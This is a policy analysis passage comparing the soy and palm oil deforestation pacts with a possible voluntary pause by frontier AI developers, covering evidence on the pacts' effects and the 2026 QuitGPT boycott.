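# Could a campaign win a voluntary industry pause in frontier AI, as campaigns did for soy and palm oil?

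## What were the soy and palm oil pacts, and what would an AI version be?

The Soy Moratorium was a voluntary agreement of 2006 under which the main soy traders in Brazil refused to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon rainforest, even where Brazilian law allowed the clearing. From 2013 the largest traders of palm oil, an ingredient in many snacks and cosmetics, made similar pledges. In both trades, environmental groups campaigned against well-known consumer brands, which then pressed the traders that supplied them. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports an estimate that the soy pact cut deforestation in the areas at risk by 35% in its first decade. The pact lasted nearly twenty years. The main traders left in January 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land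 could spur*, and a senior official at Brazil's environment ministry said he considered the pact over.

Some campaigners want a comparable commitment from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers would commit to a pause, which means they would stop training or releasing models above a stated level for a set time or until a condition is met. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that laws and treaties are the better way to get one. The group also protests outside AI companies, arguing that a company's reputation affects its customers, investors and recruitment. An AI version of the soy pact would depend on that kind of pressure, since the developers would be agreeing to pause without any law requiring it.

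### How the soy campaign worked

Greenpeace spent three years tracing the soy trade before it approached the public. *The odd couple* (Sauven, 2006) describes how Greenpeace researchers used satellite images, aerial surveillance, government documents and undercover work to follow beans from Amazon fields into the feed of chickens sold in Europe. The obvious target was Cargill, an American trader that had built a soy terminal in the Amazon port of Santarém, but few shoppers had heard of it. Paulo Adario, who led the campaign in Brazil, later told a retired McDonald's executive that Cargill was "invisible", with no shareholders to appeal to and no simple way for consumers to avoid it (Trellis, *Greenpeace, McDonald's and the power of collaboration*). He therefore went through a report on Cargill's clients and picked the most visible one, McDonald's.

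In April 2006 Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, and activists in chicken costumes entered McDonald's restaurants in seven British cities. McDonald's staff called two other conservation groups, learned that the report was broadly accurate, and by the second day had called Greenpeace. They accepted that there was a problem but rejected the proposed remedy, which seemed to them to assume that McDonald's could fix the soy trade alone. The company estimated that it accounted for less than 0.5% of soy purchases. Adario, in an anniversary essay for Greenpeace, calls McDonald's the largest buyer of Cargill's Brazilian soy at the time. Both claims may be true, since they measure against different totals. McDonald's then began recruiting other buyers, which suggests that it did not think its own volume was enough.

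ASDA, Waitrose and Marks & Spencer joined it, and the European companies formed a group to press their suppliers. In May, Greenpeace volunteers shut down Cargill's European headquarters. British buyers had already telephoned Cargill to express concern, and McDonald's told Cargill that it expected a meeting with Greenpeace to take place. Cargill negotiated, although that same month it published a reply disputing many of Greenpeace's claims, including how much of the Amazon soy occupied, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a university archive of protest campaigns.

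On 24 July two trade associations, Abiove for the soy processors and Anec for the grain exporters, announced the result. Abiove and Anec's *Announcement [Brazil]* (2006) committed their members for two years not to trade soy from the crop planted from October 2006 onwards if it came from Amazon land cleared after the day of the announcement. Greenpeace worried that two years might prove a token gesture, but the signatories kept renewing the commitment. They later moved the cut-off for clearing to July 2008, to match a new Brazilian forest law, and in 2016 they dropped the end date.

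So few firms could have this effect because so much soy passed through them. Three American companies, Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), controlled 60% of Brazil's soy production and more than three-quarters of Europe's soy crushing, according to Osava's *Soy Industry Joins Effort Against Amazon Deforestation* (2006). Adario puts the two associations' combined share at 92% of Brazilian production. Chokepoint firms are the few firms through which most of a product, or of an input to it, must pass. The traders' agreement also limited the damage that a reluctant brand could do. Kentucky Fried Chicken refused to discuss the matter, according to Greenpeace's *Victory as fast food giant pledges to help protect the Amazon* (2006), but the traders signed anyway.

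Much of this history comes from Greenpeace and McDonald's, which both had reason to present it as a success. But their opponents gave the same explanation. Within days of the traders' decision, eFeedLink's *Brazilian group denounces efforts to ban soy grown in Amazon region* (2006) reported that the farm federation of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy state, had called it "nefarious" and accused the traders of succumbing to Greenpeace.

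### Palm oil

The palm oil campaigns followed the same route, but over several years they won a series of company pledges rather than a single pact like soy's. In 2010 Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker bites into a Kit Kat and finds an orangutan's finger. Two months into the campaign Nestlé, which makes Kit Kat, agreed to drop suppliers that destroyed rainforest, according to Greenpeace's *Kit Kat maker drops suppliers who wreck orang-utan habitat* (2010). Yet Fortune (2014) judged that campaigns against single buyers had made little difference on the ground before tracing technology improved and more sustainable oil reached the market. The larger change came at Wilmar, a trader that handled 45% of the world's palm oil. During 2013 campaigners publicised the names of the brands Wilmar supplied and, according to Hurowitz's *A Landmark Year for Forests* (2014), rallied outside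 Kellogg's headquarters to demand that the cereal maker end its partnership with Wilmar. On 5 December Wilmar adopted an NDPE policy, a pledge of no deforestation, no peat development and no exploitation. The policy ruled out converting forests high in carbon or conservation value, as Center for Global Development's *A Big Deal for Tropical Forests* (2013) explains, and creating new plantations on peatland. By September 2014 Golden Agri-Resources and Cargill had made commitments too, and the three companies together accounted for 60% of globally traded palm oil, according to Forest Trends' *As Corporates Vow To Purge Deforestation From Supply Chains* (2014).

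### The AI supply chain

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Later stages shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Running the trained model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under a pause on training, a developer would give up its next, more capable model but could stay in business by selling inference on the models it already had.

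The supply chain for AI models starts with hardware. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs the chips that most developers train on. PauseAI describes all three firms as monopolies. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft fill data centres with these chips and rent out the compute. Frontier developers use it to train models, which they sell to consumers and to enterprise customers (businesses and public bodies that buy AI for their own work or products). Companies' roles overlap more than they did in soy. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out compute, trains frontier models and sells them to the public.

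| Role | Soy | Palm oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the campaign wants stopped | Farmers clearing forest | Plantation companies, including Wilmar | Frontier developers |
| Chokepoint firms | Traders: Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Dreyfus, Amaggi | Traders: Wilmar, Golden Agri-Resources, Cargill | Chip makers, cloud providers and the developers themselves |
| Buyers with a brand | McDonald's, British supermarkets | Nestlé, Kellogg's, Unilever | Enterprise customers |
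| Final users | People who eat chicken | People who buy snacks and cosmetics | People who use chatbots and AI features |

### Refusing to buy and stopping one's own work

The soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on land in the Amazon biome that was cleared after a cut-off date. They kept buying from fields already in use before then, and most of Mato Grosso's soy farms lay outside the biome. The restraint fell mainly on farmers who had cleared forest recently or hoped to, and who had not signed the pact. Brazilian law lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20% of a property, but the signatories would not buy soy from land cleared in this way after the cut-off. Years later, the farmers and their allies took the pact to Brazil's competition authority as what Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026) calls a "collective boycott by buyers". The traders left the pact after state laws withdrew tax benefits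 from participating companies.

Frontier developers have no equivalent of the soy farmers, so each signatory to an AI pact would be promising to stop its own work and would lose whatever its next model might have earned. A rival that stayed out could also take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. An AI pact should therefore be harder to win than the soy pact was. But it might provoke less resentment once in place, because the companies bearing most of the cost would have agreed to it, though chip makers and cloud providers would lose some sales without having been asked.

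Palm oil falls between the two cases. Wilmar ran plantations and also traded other growers' oil, and it pledged both to stop clearing forest and to stop buying from suppliers it knew were clearing it. Poynton (2014), in *Chapeau Wilmar*, recalls that in August 2013 he and Wilmar tried to get the major companies to make a joint commitment by the end of the year. They failed, and Wilmar went ahead alone. A year later, 96% of the industry had "more or less" followed with policies of its own.

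Poynton, who took part in the negotiations, disputes the claim that Wilmar gave in to campaigners and gives much of the credit to the convictions of its chairman, Kuok Khoon Hong. Greenpeace, by contrast, told its supporters that Wilmar "had no choice but to follow suit" after Ferrero, Mondelez and L'Oréal announced their own commitments (Richardg, 2013, *Giant palm oil trader commits to ending deforestation*). The order of events supports Greenpeace's account, and Kuok himself cited customer demand when he launched the policy. But Wilmar had been a target many times before without making such a pledge, so pressure alone does not explain the timing.

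Wilmar is a more useful precedent for an AI pause than the soy traders, because it restrained its own production and its competitors followed. But Wilmar could also impose its rule on growers who had promised nothing, because it bought from them. No frontier developer has that advantage. If Anthropic stopped training, OpenAI could continue without losing a customer.

In the closest AI equivalent of the soy pact, developers' customers or suppliers would refuse to deal with any developer that trained models above an agreed level. Enterprise customers could refuse to buy from it, much as the traders did with soy. Chip makers or cloud providers could refuse to supply it. Refusal by suppliers would differ from the soy pact, because the traders controlled farmers' access to the market, while chip makers control something developers need before they can start. PauseAI considers compute the easiest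 point at which to enforce a pause, but it has government regulation in mind.

### What a campaign could demand

Adario credited the soy campaign's speed to its simple demand. Greenpeace drew a line and said there should be no deforestation beyond it. An AI campaign would have to choose among possible demands, some of which draw a much clearer line than others.

The AI demand closest to the soy demand would be a full stop to training above some level. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A campaign could also set the level as an amount of compute or a measured ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers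 of stronger ones. He no longer objects to slowing down on those grounds, but he still rejects a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose or delay its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

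A campaign could instead ask for a pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. Amodei proposed a similar scheme, enforced by law, in June 2026. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. In a voluntary version, developers would have to agree on the tests and the consequences of failing, and the pause could cover further training as well as release. Developers might sign this more readily than a full stop because it would restrict them little until a model failed. They would also have a strong incentive to dispute what counts as failing.

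Pacing, the mildest of the demands, means slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories said the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, cited in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to leaving off a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses pacing to mean that companies take "adequate time"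 to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it.

Of the three demands, pacing has the most visible support inside the companies, but it would probably be the hardest to campaign for. A McDonald's customer could understand the difference between an old field and a felled forest, but couldn't judge whether a company had allowed "adequate time" until someone put a number on it. Amodei's later essay goes some way towards one by proposing speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

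Whichever demand a campaign chose, its chances would depend on how far AI shares four conditions that helped the commodity pacts. First, the companies at the consumer end had brands to protect, so a protest in a restaurant or a video about a chocolate bar could embarrass them within weeks. Second, an existing satellite system could detect violations by showing whether a farmer had cleared forest. Third, the firms that promised restraint gave up little, because they could buy the same commodity from other land. Fourth, a small number of traders handled most of the crop, so campaigners had few firms to persuade.

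## Did the soy and palm oil pacts work, and why?

The Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, probably by about a third on forest land where soy could grow. Researchers got that figure by comparing the Amazon with neighbouring land outside the pact, and its margin of error is wide. The palm oil pledges are harder to judge because no similar boundary separated the land they covered from the land they didn't. In both trades, governments were also acting against deforestation at the time, and some of the clearing moved elsewhere.

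### Soy fields before and after 2006

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the pact, while the rest used land that was already cleared. By 2014 the forest share had fallen to about 1%, although farmers had since added 1.3 million hectares of soy. In the Cerrado, a neighboring savanna that the pact did not cover, 11% to 23% of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

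These figures are good evidence that soy farmers followed the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule saved forest. Deforestation for all purposes had been falling since 2004, two years before the traders signed. Farmers could also comply by buying old pasture and planting soy on it, while the ranchers who sold it cleared forest somewhere else. The share of new soy planted on cleared forest could then fall to 1% even if total deforestation stayed the same.

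Gibbs and colleagues also compared the pact with Brazil's forest law. Farmers had illegally cleared forest on at least 627 soy properties in Mato Grosso during the pact, while traders had excluded only 115 properties for breaking the pact's rule. The researchers concluded that farmers were more likely to comply with the pact than with the law. But the comparison favours the pact, because the pact's rule covered only the field where the soy grew, while the law covers the whole property.

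### Deforestation with and without the pact

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues estimated how much forest Brazil would have lost without the pact in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020). They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over the farming frontier of the Amazon and the nearby Cerrado, then used satellite maps to determine whether and when each forested point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. Their main model used about 279,000 points.

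A simple comparison of the years before and after 2006 would credit the pact with everything else that changed at the time, so they added two more comparisons. One set the Amazon against the part of the Cerrado that has the same state governments and falls under many of the same federal policies. This removes the effect of soy prices, which should have moved alike on both sides of the boundary. The other set land suitable for soy against unsuitable land. It removes the effect of policies that protected all Amazon forest, because the pact should have mattered mainly where soy could grow. With "change" meaning the change in the annual deforestation rate after 2006, the estimate is:

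effect of the pact = (change on suitable Amazon land − change on suitable Cerrado land) − (change on unsuitable Amazon land − change on unsuitable Cerrado land)

In the Amazon, the deforestation rate on land suitable for soy fell by 0.98 percentage points more than the rate on unsuitable land. But in the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply, the rate on suitable land also fell relative to the rate on unsuitable land, by 0.42 points. Combining all the comparisons in one model, Heilmayr and colleagues put the pact's own effect at 0.66 points a year, give or take 0.32. They then added 0.66 points to the actual rates to estimate deforestation without the pact. By that estimate, the pact cut deforestation by 35% (95% confidence interval 19% to 51%) in its first decade, saving about 18,000 square kilometres of forest.

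The method assumes that deforestation rates on the four kinds of land would have kept moving in parallel if the traders had never signed. Nobody can test this directly, although the rates did move in parallel before 2006. Another policy that began at about the same time and affected Amazon soy land more than the other three could be mistaken for an effect of the pact. The researchers checked several such policies, including limits on farm credit and a federal blacklist of municipalities with high deforestation, and the pact's estimated effect remained.

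*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026) repeats the 2020 estimate of 35%, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. Two of the 2026 paper's authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which have both asked Brazil's Supreme Court to protect the pact.

The 2026 paper adds a projection that, without the pact, the Amazon will lose an extra 1.4 million hectares of forest over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. In the submitted version, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch and colleagues first measured recent deforestation of soy-suitable forest near the Amazon's border at about 0.65% a year. At that rate, the area would lose 1.6 million hectares by 2035. They then added the 0.66 percentage points from the 2020 study to the annual rate, which raised the loss to 3 million hectares. The extra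 1.4 million is the difference between the two totals.

This calculation assumes that ending the pact will raise the deforestation rate by 0.66 percentage points, the same amount that starting it lowered the rate. But the rate is now much lower than in the pact's first decade, so adding 0.66 points roughly doubles it. If the pact had instead been preventing the same proportion of clearing as before, 35%, ending it would add only about 0.75 million hectares, close to the bottom of the published range. The projection also leaves out the Amazon's growing biofuel industry, which could increase the loss.

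### Government action and prices

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, from 27,800 to 4,500 square kilometres a year, but the soy pact accounts for only part of the fall. Heilmayr and colleagues attribute to it a quarter of the decline on soy-suitable land since the early 2000s. The federal government also launched a plan against deforestation in 2004. It created new reserves, raised penalties and cut off credit to farmers who broke the forest law. Earlier research cited by Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that public policies had reduced Amazon deforestation by 54%.

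Falling crop prices also made clearing less profitable in the late 2000s, which helps explain why deforestation fell in general. They do not easily explain why it fell further on Amazon soy land, since farmers on both sides of the Amazon boundary sold the same crop. Prices are therefore a weaker alternative explanation than government action.

In later years, total deforestation also rose and fell more with government policy than with anything the traders did. Annual deforestation doubled between 2012 and 2019, while the pact was in force. Rachael Garrett, who studies these pledges, told Sciena in *Brazil on the wrong track* that it increased under President Jair Bolsonaro, who encouraged farmers to claim and clear land. In July 2026, six months after the main traders had left the pact, Grist's *Without stronger government action, Brazil's low deforestation in the Amazon is unlikely* reported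 that deforestation was at its lowest in a decade. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had increased policing and remote monitoring. Six months is too short to judge the effect of losing the pact, though, because land values would take years to adjust fully.

The pact also relied on the state. The traders' working group used the government's satellite data to find violations and a public register of rural properties to match them to farms. Heilmayr and colleagues compared places in the states of Mato Grosso and Pará by which of these were in operation.

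| What applied on the land | Change in annual deforestation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Property register only | −0.05 (no clear effect) |
| Pact only | −0.16 (no clear effect) |
| Pact and property register | −1.15 |
| Pact and the working group's monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact, register and monitoring | −1.53 |

The traders' refusal to buy had no measurable effect where nobody could connect a clearing to a farm. This finding calls for some caution, because the working group monitored municipalities that already grew a lot of soy, where a ban on buying had the most effect anyway, and the farmers who sold to the signatories may also have been the ones who registered. But the register alone had no measurable effect either, which suggests that the pact needed both the threat of losing buyers and a way to identify offenders.

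### Where the clearing went

Leakage is the shift of a restricted activity to places or firms that a pact does not cover. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for it in the Cerrado and found no increase in clearing near the Amazon boundary compared with places further away. Soy farms in the Amazon did not start clearing more forest for other uses either. The researchers could not rule out leakage over longer distances, which their method is poorly suited to finding. If a shortage of new soy land in the Amazon raised prices across Brazil, clearing would increase a little everywhere, so comparing places near the boundary with places further away would not reveal it.

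Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic model of world farming that does include such price effects. They assumed that nobody could clear forest for crops in municipalities where signatories bought at least 75% of the soy, and used the model to estimate where production would move. They estimated that from 2011 to 2016 the pact prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the places it controlled, but that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53% of this. About 104,000 hectares of clearing moved to other parts of the Amazon, 67,000 to the Cerrado and 44,000 to the rest of the country.

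Only about 3% leaked abroad. Brazilian and American growers compete to supply China, so when Brazil grew less soy, American farmers in the model grew more of it on existing fields. After all leakage, the pact saved 180,000 hectares worldwide, less than half the gross figure. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including full compliance wherever signatories dominated the market. But the 53% is a reason to be careful with the 35% estimate, which measures only what happened on the land under the pact, not worldwide.

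Leakage to other products is harder to count. The pact covered only soy, so farmers could still clear land for cattle or maize. The 2008 cut-off date limited this, because a rancher who cleared forest after it could not later sell the pasture to someone growing soy for the signatories. Ane Alencar of the Amazon Environmental Research Institute told Grist that the end of the pact removes this barrier. She expects soy to take over pastures cleared since 2008 and ranchers to move on to new forest.

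Some forest damage that doesn't count as deforestation also continued. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge studied four policies, including the soy pact and a similar agreement among meatpackers, and found no conclusive evidence that they slowed forest degradation, the gradual damage from fire and logging (Jenkins, 2026, *Amazon Deforestation Policies Found To Leave Forest Degradation Largely Unchecked*). The meatpackers' agreement may have pushed some operators into the less regulated timber trade (Wood Central, 2026, *Brazil Cuts Deforestation by 80 Per Cent*).

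Firms outside the pact do not seem to have started buying the soy that signatories rejected. Rausch and colleagues counted the traders buying soy in each Amazon municipality from 2004 to 2022. The number of signatories grew while the number of non-signatories hardly changed, so farmers with non-compliant soy had few new buyers. A few non-signatories could still have bought more, because the study did not report how much soy each group bought.

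### Palm oil

Estimates of the palm oil pledges' effect are less firm than the estimate for soy. The Soy Moratorium began on one day and covered one biome, so researchers could compare that biome with similar land outside it. Palm oil companies pledged at different times, and Wilmar's policy applied wherever it grew or bought oil, so researchers have no unaffected neighbouring region to use for comparison. They could compare companies that pledged early with those that pledged late, but the early ones may have had less forest left to clear or more customers who cared about deforestation.

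Two other changes at about the same time would also have reduced clearing in the forests the pledges covered. Indonesia, the largest producer, stopped issuing new licences to convert primary forest and peatland in 2011, two years before Wilmar's pledge. Palm oil prices also fell in the years around the pledges, which made planting less attractive even for companies that had made no pledge. The pledges may well have contributed, but any percentage for their separate effect would be a guess.

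Leakage is probably also worse for palm oil. Villoria and colleagues warn that their 3% figure for soy may not apply to other crops, and cite work that found much higher cross-border leakage for palm oil. Soy production can move to existing fields in the American Midwest, but oil palms grow mostly in climates that also support tropical forest, so a pledge that stops a plantation in one country may lead growers to clear forest in another.

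### What made the soy pact work

Gibbs and colleagues credit the success of the soy pact to five things:

- a small number of buyers with control over purchasing and finance
- simple requirements
- open and efficient monitoring
- government action against deforestation at the same time
- the participation of NGOs and public agencies

To explain the soy pact's success, Heilmayr and colleagues stress that its signatories bought 90% of Amazon soy. They also call public monitoring and land registration "essential preconditions". Rausch and colleagues add that complying cost farmers little, because they had millions of hectares of previously cleared land to expand onto. Amazon soy output rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School.

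This list of five overlaps with the four conditions that an AI campaign might hope to copy, but differs in two ways. It leaves out brands with a reputation to protect. Gibbs and colleagues mention pressure from retailers only as the reason the traders signed, so brands may matter more for winning a pact than for making it work. The researchers' list also includes government support, which the four conditions omit even though the soy pact broke down once state governments turned against it.

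Two successes are a weak basis for any list of favourable conditions. People study soy and palm oil because companies gave in to campaigners, and a failed campaign might have had all the same advantages. The conditions also occurred together, so it is hard to tell which ones the pacts needed. The two cases are not independent either, since Greenpeace campaigned in both, Cargill traded in both, and the palm oil campaigners could learn from the soy deal.

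Soy traders also made pledges covering the neighboring Cerrado, where seven large companies control about two-thirds of the market. They did not carry out those pledges along their whole supply chains, according to Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022). Gollnow, Cammelli and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness*, estimate that deforestation for soy there could have been 46% lower if the companies had been as effective as in the Amazon. A concentrated market and a public promise were evidently not enough. Shared monitoring seems to be what was missing, but the law also protects the Cerrado less strictly than the Amazon, which may explain some of the difference.

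A pledge in the meat trade also failed. In July 2026, JBS, the world's largest meat producer, abandoned its promise of net-zero deforestation by 2040, Grist reports. A year earlier, its chief sustainability officer had admitted that the promise was only ever aspirational. JBS was well known and under pressure from campaigners, but it had made the promise alone and set a distant deadline.

Monitoring therefore has the best support of the four conditions, because researchers could compare places with and without it. A concentrated market has some support from the contrast between the Amazon, where signatories bought nearly all the soy, and places where they bought less. The evidence for brand pressure and low-cost restraint comes mainly from how the campaigns unfolded. Both trades had both of these conditions, so we can't tell from either pact whether a campaign could succeed without them.

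## Can customers put pressure on AI developers?

Customers can embarrass an AI developer and switch to a rival, as some ChatGPT users did in 2026. Causing a pause would be much harder, because the rivals are training more capable models too. Business customers now provide most of the revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they have mainly pushed for lower prices and fewer restrictions.

### Why McDonald's and Nestlé were good targets

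Soy for chicken feed was a small part of the cost of a McDonald's meal, and palm oil was only one ingredient in Nestlé's Kit Kat. Both companies could demand better sourcing without changing what they sold, because soy grown on existing farmland is the same as soy grown on newly cleared land. They also had famous brands, and defending a cheap ingredient wasn't worth the harm to their reputations.

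AI also has famous brands, and they belong to the developers themselves. Unlike Cargill, OpenAI sells directly to the public, and by March 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). A campaign against OpenAI therefore doesn't need to work through a well-known corporate customer such as McDonald's.

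In other ways a chatbot is a worse target than a chicken meal. The AI model is almost the whole product, so a developer that agreed to pause would give up the next version of what it sells. It also can't do what Nestlé did and switch to a cleaner supplier. Users who dislike how fast OpenAI is developing AI can complain or leave, but they can't ask for the same chatbot made in a more acceptable way.

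### Who pays the developers

Consumers account for a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than they did at the start of 2026, when they brought in about 60% (The Next Web, *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, 2026). By August, businesses were bringing in more revenue than consumers. In October, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the split as roughly even (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*). On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said enterprise sales now made up the majority (CNA, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if the business share is a little over half.

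OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a full year from a recent month or quarter, is about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). This replaces an earlier estimate of nearly $70 billion. If about half of that revenue comes from consumers, they pay OpenAI something like $25 billion a year.

Anthropic depends more heavily on businesses. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company said that fees based on use would remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Businesses pay most of those fees, and subscriptions such as Claude Pro bring in much of the remaining revenue. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. On that estimate, even a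 complete consumer boycott would leave the company with about four-fifths of its revenue.

### The QuitGPT boycott

In late January 2026 a few dozen left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties launched QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel ChatGPT. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes their reasons. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, and the US immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The organisers had also seen a video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, who argued that if OpenAI lost subscribers, it could shake the stock market and so pressure the president.

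A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then gave the boycott a much larger audience. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and it lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, and celebrities including Mark Ruffalo and Katy Perry supported the boycott. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* lists grievances about political donations and government work, but none about the pace of AI development. QuitGPT therefore tests whether customers can hurt a developer, but not whether they would do so to win a pause.

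The number of participants is uncertain. In mid-February the organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed up on their website. They later claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, but according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026), nobody had independently verified that figure. By early March the claim had reached 2.5 million, though KTVU reported that this included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott.

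Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its weekly users. If all of them had been paying $20 a month for the Plus subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, about 3% of its annualized revenue of roughly $20 billion at the end of 2025. The true loss must have been smaller, since most people use ChatGPT without paying.

Independent data confirm that people reacted to the Pentagon deal. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. These daily changes don't measure what share of users left, so downloads and daily use are more informative.

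| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Worldwide daily users, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

Some of the fall in ChatGPT use that weekend was probably normal, since many people use it for work or school. It had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier. Visits to its website fell further, by 17% on the Sunday, though Lee seems to compare that Sunday with the Monday before.

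Many of those who left appear to have gone to Claude, which QuitGPT had recommended along with Google's Gemini. Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to first on 28 February. On 2 March it overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Similarweb, another data firm, found that Claude's US downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that politics might not be the only cause (Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026)). Even after the surge, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's.

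The boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's growth. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that its products had more than one billion weekly users. Brockman said in November that consumer revenue had kept growing, Perez (2026) reported in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. Nobody can tell from these totals whether ChatGPT would have grown faster without the boycott, but a campaign that needs to frighten a company would want a larger effect than this.

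The boycott probably didn't slow the industry either, because it moved customers from one frontier developer to another. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday. Anthropic could spend that money on training its next model.

QuitGPT offers a pause campaign some encouragement, because a reputation for restraint can evidently attract customers. Many consumers rewarded Anthropic for giving up a contract on principle, even though OpenAI's own deal had limits similar to the ones Anthropic wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But these customers gave up very little by switching, because Claude was a good chatbot too. A developer that stopped training would have the same appeal at first, but its chatbot would fall behind as rivals released better ones.

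The organisers of QuitGPT believe that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy, according to Resist and Unsubscribe, the website of Galloway's own campaign. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude is narrow and easy, but boycotting every developer that refused to pause would mean giving up all the leading chatbots at once. Campaigners could narrow the boycott to one developer, asking it to promise to pause if its rivals made the same promise. Users could switch to a rival while they waited, but that rival would gain from the boycott and so have a reason not to make the promise itself.

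Dana Fisher, a sociologist interviewed about QuitGPT, said that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, although a large enough one can. But McDonald's called Greenpeace on the second day of the soy protests, before it could have lost many sales, because it was worried about its reputation. OpenAI had less reason to worry, because its users had joined ChatGPT for what it could do and most of them stayed.

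### What business customers ask for

A few business customers have far more financial leverage over an AI developer than consumers who boycott it. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The five customers therefore spent about $8 billion. Over the same nine months, 2.5 million people paying $20 a month would have spent $450 million.

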